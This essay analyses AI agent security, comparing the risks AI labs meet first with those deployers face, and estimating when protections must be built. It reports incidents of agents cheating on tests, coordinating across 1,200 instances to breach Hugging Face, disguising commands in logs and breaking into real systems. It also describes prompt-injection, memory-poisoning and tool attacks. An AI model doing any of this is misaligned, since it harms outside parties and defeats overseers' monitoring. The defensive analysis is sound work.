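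AI agents will only partly solve data problems. They can clean up files and convert old formats, but they can't access knowledge that exists only in people's heads or authorise themselves to use patient records. Companies will probably redesign work faster once they can copy designs that succeeded elsewhere. The history of electrification suggests that this copying can happen quickly after a long wait.

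The time legal review takes depends least on the quality of the model. A regulator may approve a more reliable system sooner, but it still needs evidence from real use. For medical systems, gathering that evidence takes time because patients recover no faster than before. Security review could even take longer, because a more capable agent can do more in an organisation's systems and so gives the organisation more to check.

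The delay is therefore most dependable in hospitals and other heavily regulated organisations, and least dependable in software companies, where results are easy to test and most systems are already modern. Coding assistants became widespread among developers within one to four years of their release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Even in a hospital, the delay applies only to systems that go through review, so the billing office may get an agent years before the clinic does, through an update to software it already has.

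## What AI companies and other organisations each have to secure

Time to prepare helps deployers only with security problems that labs face first. A hospital, for example, will never face some of the labs' problems, and some of its own will start the day it connects an AI system to its email. The table sorts the main security needs by who has them and when.

| Who has the need | What they have to secure | When deployers face it |
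|---|---|---|
| Labs only | Model weights; training and evaluation systems; unreleased models that run without the usual safeguards | Rarely, unless they train or host models themselves |
| Labs early, deployers later | Many agents working at once with real credentials; agents that go beyond their task; logs too long for people to read | As their depth of use grows |
| Deployers from the start | Agents that read customers' mail and web pages; old systems; regulated data; dependence on vendors; security work with few specialists | With the first connected AI tool, or even before it |

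### What only labs have to protect

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the lab's safeguards, monitoring or limits on who may use it. A bank that uses a model on the vendor's servers doesn't hold the weights, so it can't lose them. But a bank that trains an open model further on its own customer records has to protect the resulting weights, because the model may reproduce parts of those records.

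Labs also have to keep their training systems sound, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. It found an unknown flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. During one training run, agents probed the systems around them more and more often, and the training reinforced this. That run contributed to a model that later led a break-in at another company. Deployers don't have training runs to protect, but the models they buy may have learned behaviours from flaws in the lab's training.

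To find out the worst a model could do, a lab tests it with some safeguards removed, which makes the lab's test systems more dangerous than the product it sells. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in one such test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Most customers therefore have protections that the lab's testers did not. Organisations that run open models on their own computers may lack these protections, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. These organisations may therefore soon need to guard against the same dangers as the labs.

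### Many agents at once

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal service that they used to install software, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

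Much of this activity came from tasks that the agents could not solve. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scoring software would also check how they had found it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the software did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

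Few companies will ask their agents to attack software, but many will give an agent a task that turns out to be impossible. Suppose an agent has to reconcile two ledgers, one of which is missing a month of records. If it keeps trying and can edit both ledgers, it may change an entry to make the totals match. Companies should therefore accept "this can't be done" as a result.

Agents working on separate tasks can also affect each other if they share a service, such as a folder or ticket system, that lets one agent's text reach another. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent recognised that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, and the first agent took this as authorisation. A company's purchasing agent could accept a scheduling agent's approval in the same way, even though the scheduling agent has no authority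 over spending.

It can also be hard to trace where an agent's task came from. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Other agents passed parts of those assignments on, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to this one. An employer who asks why an agent did something may have to follow a chain of instructions through several other agents.

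The investigation shows how hard such records are to read. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI working with about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, most of which an ordinary security team could not afford for one incident. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands. All the cases they saw were small in scale, but a company can't assume that an agent's log is accurate if the agent can influence what goes into it.

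OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, and used it on most of its staff's coding agents but not on these tests. OpenAI says that if the current version had been running, its security team would have received an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, employees had also noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

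IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes these missed warnings, which may be the most useful part of the case for deployers. A company can buy good monitoring software and still fail in the same way if the software covers only some of its agents, or if the employee who sees the first warning doesn't know whom to tell.

### Agents that go beyond their task

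Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each case involved a single agent. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

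In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional target. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company's systems were reachable from the test network. It then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic reran parts of the case with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

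Companies have long tolerated excessive permissions because most staff never use them. Agents make this riskier because an agent may conclude that it is free to use whatever it can open, while an employee who finds the salary folder open to everyone will usually understand that this is a mistake. Anthropic's reruns suggest that clear written limits help, at least with this model.

In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic then reran the case with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

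Anthropic tested monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they treated the claim that nothing was real as true. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A company that supervises agents, such as a bank, should therefore compare what an agent did with what it was supposed to do, and give less weight to the agent's explanations.

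Anthropic also had trouble finding the cases in its own records. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent and found three incidents. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious as these four. A deployer that starts keeping agent logs only after an incident would have no earlier logs to search.

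Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models always correctly stated that they were in a simulation before doing harm, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act in real systems. If the improvement is real, organisations that deploy AI late benefit from it without doing any security work of their own.

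The two labs' problems will reach deployers at different times. In June 2026, most Codex users at OpenAI's customers were not yet running agents in parallel, so they were some way from having to supervise many agents. But even one agent can go beyond its task, as in the case of the Australian gym's booking system.

### AI models as insiders

Companies already think about insider risk, the risk that trusted people will misuse their access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this concept to AI models. The memorandum, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, is about US government agencies and contractors, but its reasoning applies to any deployer with secrets to keep.

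Under the official US definitions of insider risk, a person must have authorised access to information or systems and use it in a way that causes harm, on purpose or by accident. Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI models now meet both conditions. For access, they cite GenAI.mil, a US military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on it may work with the military's most sensitive unclassified data. The evidence of harmful action comes mostly from tests, in which models have attempted blackmail and sabotage and have secretly tried to gain access to restricted tools. They acknowledge that models which do this in a test designed to provoke it won't necessarily do it at work.

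Existing rules on insider risk mostly refer to "a person" or to "personnel". An agency may therefore vet an analyst, monitor her computer and withdraw her access if she behaves strangely, but do none of this for an AI agent that reads the same files. Pistillo and colleagues recommend that agencies test models under hostile conditions in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and add controls that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and monitoring. Agencies should also decide in advance what behaviour would lead them to withdraw a model's access.

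The memorandum calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people, which goes too far. An agency can deter many employees with the threat of prosecution, but not a model. Copies of a model also share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest, whereas employees differ. On the other hand, Anthropic could replay its incidents with altered evidence to see what would have changed the model's behaviour, which no employer can do with a member of staff. The comparison with insiders is still useful because it directs attention to access, which an organisation can control without settling what a model intends.

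The military examples also suggest that AI labs don't always go first. Some government agencies, which the Census Bureau's survey leaves out, may already give AI agents access to more sensitive data than many private companies will for years.

### Three ways to attack a deployer's agents

No outside attacker caused the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a deployer that serves the public has to expect attackers from the first day, because its agents read what customers, suppliers and strangers send. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes three main kinds of attack: prompt injection, memory poisoning and compromised tools.

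**Prompt injection** works when a system has no clear separation between trusted instructions and the outside material it processes. An attacker can type malicious instructions straight into the system, which is a direct injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts them in a web page, document or other source that the system will read later. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that manages a user's email:

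1. A stranger sends the user an email that contains hidden instructions.
2. The agent reads the email as part of its normal work.
3. The model fails to recognise the hidden text as untrusted and follows it as if it came from the user.
4. The agent collects sensitive messages from the inbox.
5. The agent forwards them to the attacker.

The theft is possible only if the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can send messages to outsiders, a combination some security specialists call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft but usually makes the agent less useful. An insurer's claims agent, for example, needs all three because it has to read letters from strangers, open policy files and reply. Removing one also doesn't prevent every other kind of attack. An agent that can't send messages to outsiders could still obey an injected instruction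 to cancel a policy.

**Memory poisoning** is a slower attack. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next so that they can work on long tasks. An attacker who can influence those notes can change how the agent behaves later. Suppose a fraudster poses as one of a company's suppliers and emails the company a new bank account number. The company's agent saves the number as a fact about the supplier. Weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay a genuine invoice, and the agent sends the money to the fraudster. That day's log shows only an ordinary request from an employee. The false note can keep causing harm after the original email is gone, and it can spread if other agents use the same memory.

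**Compromised tools** give an attacker two ways to cause harm. An agent might use an outside tool to convert currencies or look up addresses. An attacker who takes over the tool can use it to run malicious code, as with any compromised program. The attacker can also put instructions in the tool's answers, which the agent feeds directly into the model's reasoning. The harm depends on what data the tool can reach, what it can change and whether it can communicate with outside systems. A deployer may have a weakness from such a tool that neither it nor the AI lab knows about.

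Labs can train models to resist these attacks, but deployers decide how much damage a successful attack can do by choosing which files, tools and stored passwords an agent can reach. Deployers can also require a person to approve important actions. The Forum warns that this may create only an illusion of oversight if users approve requests without reading them.

Deployers also have security needs that predate their use of AI. A hospital's old record system may have no way to let an agent see one patient's file without opening all of them. If the agent leaks those files, the hospital may also have broken privacy law. Deployers also depend on vendors. Those who had built on Claude Fable 5 lost access when Anthropic suspended it in June 2026. Finally, few deployers have the specialists that a lab can call on. A regional hospital may have two people to run all of its IT. After the July incident,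 OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike, as well as METR and Redwood Research, and redirected its own staff to security work.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. One of Binance's own AI tools helped them steal it. Muncaster's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (2026) gives the company's account.

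In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's digital wallets downloaded a tampered version of a common software tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the hackers had learned what his job was. In September, they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and got him to download an "assignment" with hidden malicious code onto his work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer to access an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third engineer. Nine days later, they launched the theft from the third engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first.

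Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the new element in the attack was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The fake recruiter, malicious file, stolen credentials and overly broad permission are all familiar, and none requires an AI model. Segal called the attack the first large incident on the public record to raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

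An internal AI tool connected to many employees' machines can give an intruder on one machine a way to reach others. This danger differs from prompt injection because the model's resistance to hidden instructions may matter little if the intruder is logged in as an employee. Muncaster reports that Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls.

Binance's use of AI may have weakened its defences more generally. One of its two chief executives said in November that the company had loosened some staff permissions during that year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* (2026). Binance now plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require. The statement doesn't link the looser permissions to the theft, but it shows how a company rushing to benefit from AI can give up existing protections without any new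 kind of attack.

### A lab as an ordinary deployer

AI labs also pay salaries and bill customers, and they buy much of the software for this from the same suppliers as everyone else. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through such software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws.

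凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on Washington Post reporting, includes Anthropic's statement that Cathedral first spent several days trying and failing to break into software Anthropic had written itself. Cathedral then turned to commercial products that many companies use for sales and administration, and through them reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and Slack conversations about advanced models. It did not reach the model weights, the AI systems' code or customers' conversations with Claude.

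Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for American companies, since flaws in ordinary business software were enough to get into one of the most advanced. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and breaking the programme's rules. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings at the newspaper's request and considered them significant. He said that connections to outside software are a problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

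Cathedral sells AI security tools and gains from alarming results, while Anthropic has a reputation to defend. But neither disputes how the intruders got in, which is what matters for other organisations. The protections around Anthropic's models, its most specialised, held. The intruders got in through products that a bank or a hospital might also use. Deployers had the same weakness at the same time, so Anthropic's experience gave them no advance notice, and most would have had less monitoring to catch an intrusion.

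### How much of the deployers' list is the labs' list delayed

Labs have been the first to face three of the eight deployer needs in the table: running many agents with real credentials, keeping agents within their task, and checking logs that nobody can read in full. Prompt injection partly fits this pattern, because labs do much of the work on making models resist it. But a deployer needs protection as soon as its agent opens a stranger's email, whatever stage the labs have reached.

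Even among those three, the delay varies. A company needs to keep agents within their task as soon as one can change a record or send a message. Many deployers are already at that point, since some of the plugins their staff use let an agent do such things. Most organisations have yet to face large numbers of simultaneous agents and the unreadable logs they produce. By this count, only about a quarter of the items on the deployers' list are lab problems that have yet to reach deployers.

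The proportion is higher for a software company with its own security team, which has already done much of the security work specific to deployers. A hospital can learn more about handling old systems, privacy obligations and suppliers from other hospitals than from OpenAI.

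## When slow adoption gives time to prepare

Whether a protection can be ready in time comes down to a subtraction. If a security need becomes pressing on date L at labs and on date D for a stated share of deployers, the preparation window is D − L. The lead time has three parts:

lead time = research + building + uptake

Research means finding out what works. Building turns the result into something an organisation can run, and uptake lasts until the stated share of deployers are running it. To arrive in time, the work has to start no later than

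latest start = D − lead time = L + (window − lead time)

If the lead time is longer than the window, this date falls before the labs' problem is visible.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the window is nine months (the middle of the range for the use lag at OpenAI's paying customers) and that a protection takes three months to research, six to build and twelve to reach deployers. The protection's lead time is then 21 months, so work has to start 12 months before the problem appears at labs for the protection to reach deployers in time.

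Now suppose a vendor builds the same protection into a product that deployers already use and turns it on by default. If uptake then takes two months, the lead time is 11 months, and work has to start two months before the problem appears at the labs.

For typical firms, which may be two to three years behind the heaviest users, the table assumes a window of 30 months.

| Deployers | Protection | Window | Lead time | Latest start |
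|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average paying customer | Optional | 9 months | 21 months | 12 months before the problem appears at labs |
| Average paying customer | On by default | 9 months | 11 months | 2 months before |
| Typical firm | Optional | 30 months | 21 months | 9 months after |
| Typical firm | On by default | 30 months | 11 months | 19 months after |

The adoption lag alone gives typical firms enough time to prepare, but not the average paying customer. Protecting such customers requires security work that starts before the need is visible.

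Some of the work can wait until the problem appears at labs. If the research is finished by then, building a default protection and getting it to deployers takes another eight months, which fits into a nine-month window. Only the three months of research then have to be done based on a forecast. For an optional protection, the remaining work takes 18 months, so half of that work would also have to be done based on a forecast.

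The sum is too strict in that teams can overlap the stages, for example by testing an early version with a few customers, and a late protection still helps everyone who hasn't yet reached the problem. It is also too generous, because it assumes that a deployer needs protection only after it adopts AI, but attackers who use AI can target it before then.

### How long building and uptake take

Anthropic's experience with Claude Code gives a rough check on the nine months for research and building. The tool came out as a research preview in February 2025, and at first it asked users for permission before it changed files or ran commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that "approval fatigue" set in within weeks, as users who saw more requests paid less attention to each one. On 8 October, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced features based on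 sandboxing, which sets fixed limits within which the agent can work freely. This protection came between seven and eight months after launch. Anthropic has strong engineers and full control of the product, so an outside team would probably need longer.

In 2011, Google began to offer Gmail users a second check at sign-in, such as a prompt on their phone, as well as their password. Seven years later, fewer than 10% of active Google accounts had it turned on, according to Dark Reading's *Less than 10% of Gmail Users Employ Two-Factor Authentication* (2018).

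In 2021 Google began turning on two-step verification for users automatically. Google's *Making sign-in safer and more convenient* set a target of 150 million more users by the end of that year. By early February 2022 Google had passed that number, and Kim (2022), in *Making you safer with 2SV*, reported that half as many of these users' accounts were being compromised as before. Kim gives no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the fall in compromised accounts. The difference in uptake is much too large for other changes to explain.

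These were personal accounts, and a company's IT department may delay a new default until the department has tested it. Two months is therefore optimistic for organisations. If uptake takes six months instead, the lead time in the example rises to 15 months, and work has to start six months before the labs' problem appears.

### Why an early default is cheap

A default is easier to set before anyone has built systems that depend on a different one. Amazon set one late for its cloud storage service, S3, which opened on 14 March 2006. Customers store files in containers called buckets, which have always been private unless the customer opens them, but many customers opened theirs to the whole internet by mistake.

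Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, checked 240,461 Amazon S3 storage buckets in June 2018. Anyone could list the files in 11.01% of them, read files in 8.46% and write to 2.29%. Some owners will have wanted this, since websites use buckets to serve public images. The researchers found buckets partly by guessing names and following links from popular websites, so the percentages may not hold for S3 as a whole. Still, some of the readable buckets appeared to contain private keys and copies of databases. In February 2018, the Los Angeles Times website had served code that mined cryptocurrency on readers' computers, because strangers could overwrite files in one of the newspaper's buckets.

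Amazon added a guard called Block Public Access in 2018. It rejects any attempt to make a bucket public until the customer turns it off. As AWS's *Heads-Up* explains, the guard became the default for all new buckets only in April 2023. Before that, it was the default for buckets that customers created through Amazon's web console, but not for those they created with their own software. The full default came 17 years after S3 launched and about five years after Amazon built the guard.

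By then, customers had years of scripts and templates that might rely on public buckets, and Amazon told them to review all of these. Amazon also takes pride in not breaking old software. AWS's *Twenty years of Amazon S3 and building what's next* (2026) points out that code written for S3 in 2006 still works unchanged. That commitment makes it hard to tighten a default for existing customers, a problem Amazon didn't have in 2006, when there were no old scripts to break. The 2023 change applied only to new buckets.

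Email is harder to fix, because no single company can change the default. Its protocol has no built-in security features, so anyone can forge a sender's address. Engineers later added three checks, which each domain owner has to set up. Tatang, Zettl and Holz (2021), in *The Evolution of DNS-based Email Authentication*, found that only about 3% of the domains they measured used all three. If AI agents from different companies come to exchange messages over an equally open protocol, its designers have an unusually good chance to include security from the start.

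Amazon may not have known in 2006 how often customers would open buckets by accident, so the need for its guard is easier to see in hindsight. With AI agents, the labs' own use can supply some of this kind of knowledge early, by showing which precautions people drop once an agent becomes useful enough. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. A security planner who relied on company policy in 2025 would have ruled out the risk of an agent taking down such a service.

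### Objections to working early

Forecasts of security needs may be wrong, in which case work based on them is wasted. One forecast from late 2025 held up well. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Lahav described a simulated security task in which one model decided it had worked long enough and persuaded a second model to take a break too. He expected models to get past companies' real defences within one to three years unless protections improved. About nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of them went ahead because another agent had told it to. But this is one success chosen in hindsight, and nobody has published a list of failed forecasts.

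Developers can limit the waste by researching more possible needs than they build protections for. If a team researches four possible needs for three months each and only one turns out to be real, it wastes nine months of work. If it also spends six months building a protection for each, it wastes 27. A team can also build a protection and leave it switched off. Lahav warned that defences which reduce productivity do real harm if companies deploy them too early, and recommended measuring what models can do before deciding when to deploy each defence.

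Early tools could also be obsolete by the time they are ready, because AI products change so fast. *Betting against the models*, an essay by a developer of AI agents for security work, argues this about startups that sell filters for prompt injection. New models come out every 6 to 12 months, and one release can remove a whole class of weaknesses and make the startup's product unnecessary. The 21-month lead time in the example spans roughly two to three release cycles.

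That is a good reason not to spend 21 months on a filter for one model's weaknesses, but it applies less to tools that don't depend on how a model works inside. *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay by a member of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, predicts that much of the work on access control, monitoring and testing will carry over to later systems. For instance, even if a model's reasoning becomes unreadable, the code it writes and its messages to other software will probably stay readable for longer. The essay says its case depends heavily on this assumption.

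The two essays disagree about access control. *Betting against the models* argues that restricting what an agent can see is a losing bet, because an agent with little information is of little use. This may well be true of rules that try to anticipate every situation. But Anthropic, which has a commercial reason to make its agents useful, reports that it has put most of its engineering effort in this area into limiting what agents can reach. Simple limits on access look like one of the safer things to work on early.

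Labs and some governments already pay for protection before they feel the need, though some critics doubt that anyone will. The British government, for example, is a customer of Lahav's company, Irregular. *Betting against the models* roughly estimates that investors have put more than $300 million into startups that secure AI, but argues that much of it goes to temporary problems. So there are too few buyers for protection that won't be needed for another year or two. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that companies could create a market for it now, but that the market would take years to appear without a deliberate effort.

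Vendors can prepare for later security needs by selling something that customers already want. A company that buys monitoring to stop leaks of customer data can use much of the same system when it has a hundred AI agents to watch. But customers can also pull a vendor away from its purpose. A firm that tests models for safety may find that labs pay more for tests of capability or for training material, and gradually move into that business. Protections with no buyer need money from governments or charities, or a vendor that includes them in a product people already pay for.

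Model makers may also solve these problems themselves. *Betting against the models* predicts that they will solve prompt injections in pages the model knows to be untrusted, but that injections will persist when the malicious request comes from a source the agent has reason to trust.

A test at Anthropic in February 2026 supports this distinction. A researcher posing as a colleague emailed an employee a prompt and persuaded them to run it in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to read a file of passwords and send it to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. The instruction came from Claude's own user, so there was little to indicate an attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocking the outgoing connection, would have prevented this, and that defences in the model will never be completely effective.

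AI labs will probably still fix much of the security problem, and their fixes reach customers quickly because they come with the product. Outside developers should therefore leave the weaknesses of particular models to the labs and work on securing what surrounds the model.

Finally, the lag may shrink. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. This growth doesn't prove that customers are catching up, because the labs' own use is deepening too, but it makes it risky to assume the lag is fixed. For each month the window shortens, the latest start date for security work moves a month earlier. If the typical firm's window were 15 months instead of 30, work on an optional protection that could have started as late as nine months after the labs' problem would have to start six months before it.

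A shrinking lag is therefore a reason to start sooner and to prefer protections that are on by default, though it does weaken the claim that slow adoption gives deployers time. If the window fell to three months, even a default protection whose research was already complete would arrive five months late. Developers would then also have to build on forecasts, and could learn little from the labs before committing themselves.

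### Where security specialists should work

Specialists who want to do this work disagree about whether to join a lab or an organisation that deploys AI. Labs have the unreleased models, the records of what went wrong and the power to change a product for every customer at once. *The case for AGI safety products* argues that people can still have the most influence at the AI companies. It also argues that independent firms should add further layers of defence, because labs that are racing one another are unlikely to cover everything.

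BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and a programme for people starting companies in the field, argues for working outside the labs, because most AI deployment happens in businesses, governments and consumer products, and because one more person in a large organisation often changes little. It compares this to card fraud. In a sense all fraud happens at the bank, which releases the money, but the shop's terminal, the payment processor and the card network can each stop some of it, so it would make little sense for every fraud specialist to work at a bank.

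Both sources have a stake in the answer. Apollo Research has begun to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, and BlueDot Impact recruits founders. BlueDot suggests that getting a safety product to market six months sooner could be decisive. The worked example shows that this depends on how late the protection would otherwise be. Six months would be enough for one that was going to be two months late, but one that was going to be a year late would still arrive six months late.

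Banking offers some support for putting specialists in the organisations that use the technology. In 2011, US regulators told banks to check the financial models they rely on, including models they buy, because a model that is safe for one purpose can be dangerous for another. An AI agent's risk also depends on its use, including which records it can open and who can send it messages, and the lab that trained the model usually doesn't know these details.

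A lab can also miss what its customers need. Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a sealed virtual computer to limit the damage the agent could do. This also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent, and their security teams asked why. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Someone who had worked in a bank's security team might have raised the question before launch, so labs have reason to hire people from the organisations that deploy their AI.

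Where a specialist is most useful depends on which part of the lead time is delaying a protection. Research into problems that only labs have met so far needs people at the labs, or outsiders with access to the labs' records. Adding a missing default needs someone at the vendor. Uptake involves some decisions that no vendor can make, such as which patient files a hospital's scheduling agent should open, and these need people who know the hospital. They are also the ones who can meet the security needs that deployers have from the start, which make up most of the list.

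Few small organisations can hire such a person. A hospital with two IT staff may benefit most from a specialist at the company that supplies its patient record system, who can set sensible permissions for hundreds of hospitals.

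## AI-assisted attacks that reach organisations before they adopt

Slow adoption of AI does not delay attacks by criminals who use it, because even a hospital without AI tools has email accounts, a website and a patient record system that they can attack. The time the hospital has to prepare depends on how soon attackers get a capability after the labs do.

Every organisation therefore has one period to prepare for its own use of AI and another to prepare for attackers' use of it, and the two can differ widely in length. A typical firm may need 30 months to use AI as heavily as the leading tenth of firms do today. If attackers get a new hacking capability seven months after the labs do, the firm has 30 months to learn how to supervise large numbers of agents, but only seven to defend against the attackers. Criminals also face few of the limits on adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe,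 since a gang needs no legal review and can tolerate an unreliable tool.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can strengthen their defences. Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users indefinitely.

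Toner thinks this would fail because a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach, even as the best models get more expensive to train. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which by one estimate cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A government can track the few companies that train the most expensive models, but every year more people can afford a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to hack a power grid. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

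Labs and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier. Forecasting matters because many protections take longer to prepare than the buffer lasts. In the earlier example, a protection that vendors turn on by default had a lead time of 11 months, and an optional one had a lead time of 21 months. If attackers get a capability seven months after labs do, work would have to start four months before the capability appears at a lab for the default protection, and 14 months before for the optional one. Existing defences such as software updates and backups need no research, so organisations can still put them in place after the capability appears.

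Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too hard. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Where organisations can interrupt an attack

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how they spread. They divide the path to harm into five steps, and the table shows these steps for a hospital.

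| Step | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A lab trains a model that can exploit software flaws | The lab trains the model to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Attackers get this model or a similar one | Staged access |
| Use | A gang turns the model on the hospital | Avoidance, such as a credible threat of prosecution |
| Initial harm | The gang gets into the patient records | Defence, such as fixing the flaw first |
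| Impact | Doctors can't see the records and cancel operations | Remedy, such as backups and plans for working on paper |

Only measures at the last three steps count as adaptation. The hospital has no say over the first two steps and little over the third, so it works mostly on defence and remedy.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies and forecasts risks, assesses possible responses, then carries them out and measures the results. Carrying out a response can be slow even when everybody knows what to do. For example, society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers.

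### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Researchers can estimate the length of the buffer by measuring how long open-weight models take to match the labs' best models. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and users can often remove its safeguards. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it, but the testers got past these refusals by trying again.

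The latest estimate, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to 16 October 2026, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked first among open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

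AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. In simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. A real break-in is more like the second test, but AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since July.

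Open-weight models are closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI estimates that their average lag in general ability has been four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

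Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored below Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench, which suggests that the lag remains. Z.ai's own results put the model ahead of both on CyberGym, an easier test built on known software flaws, with a score of 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI suspects that top models had already come close to the highest score CyberGym allows, which would make it a poor way to rank them.

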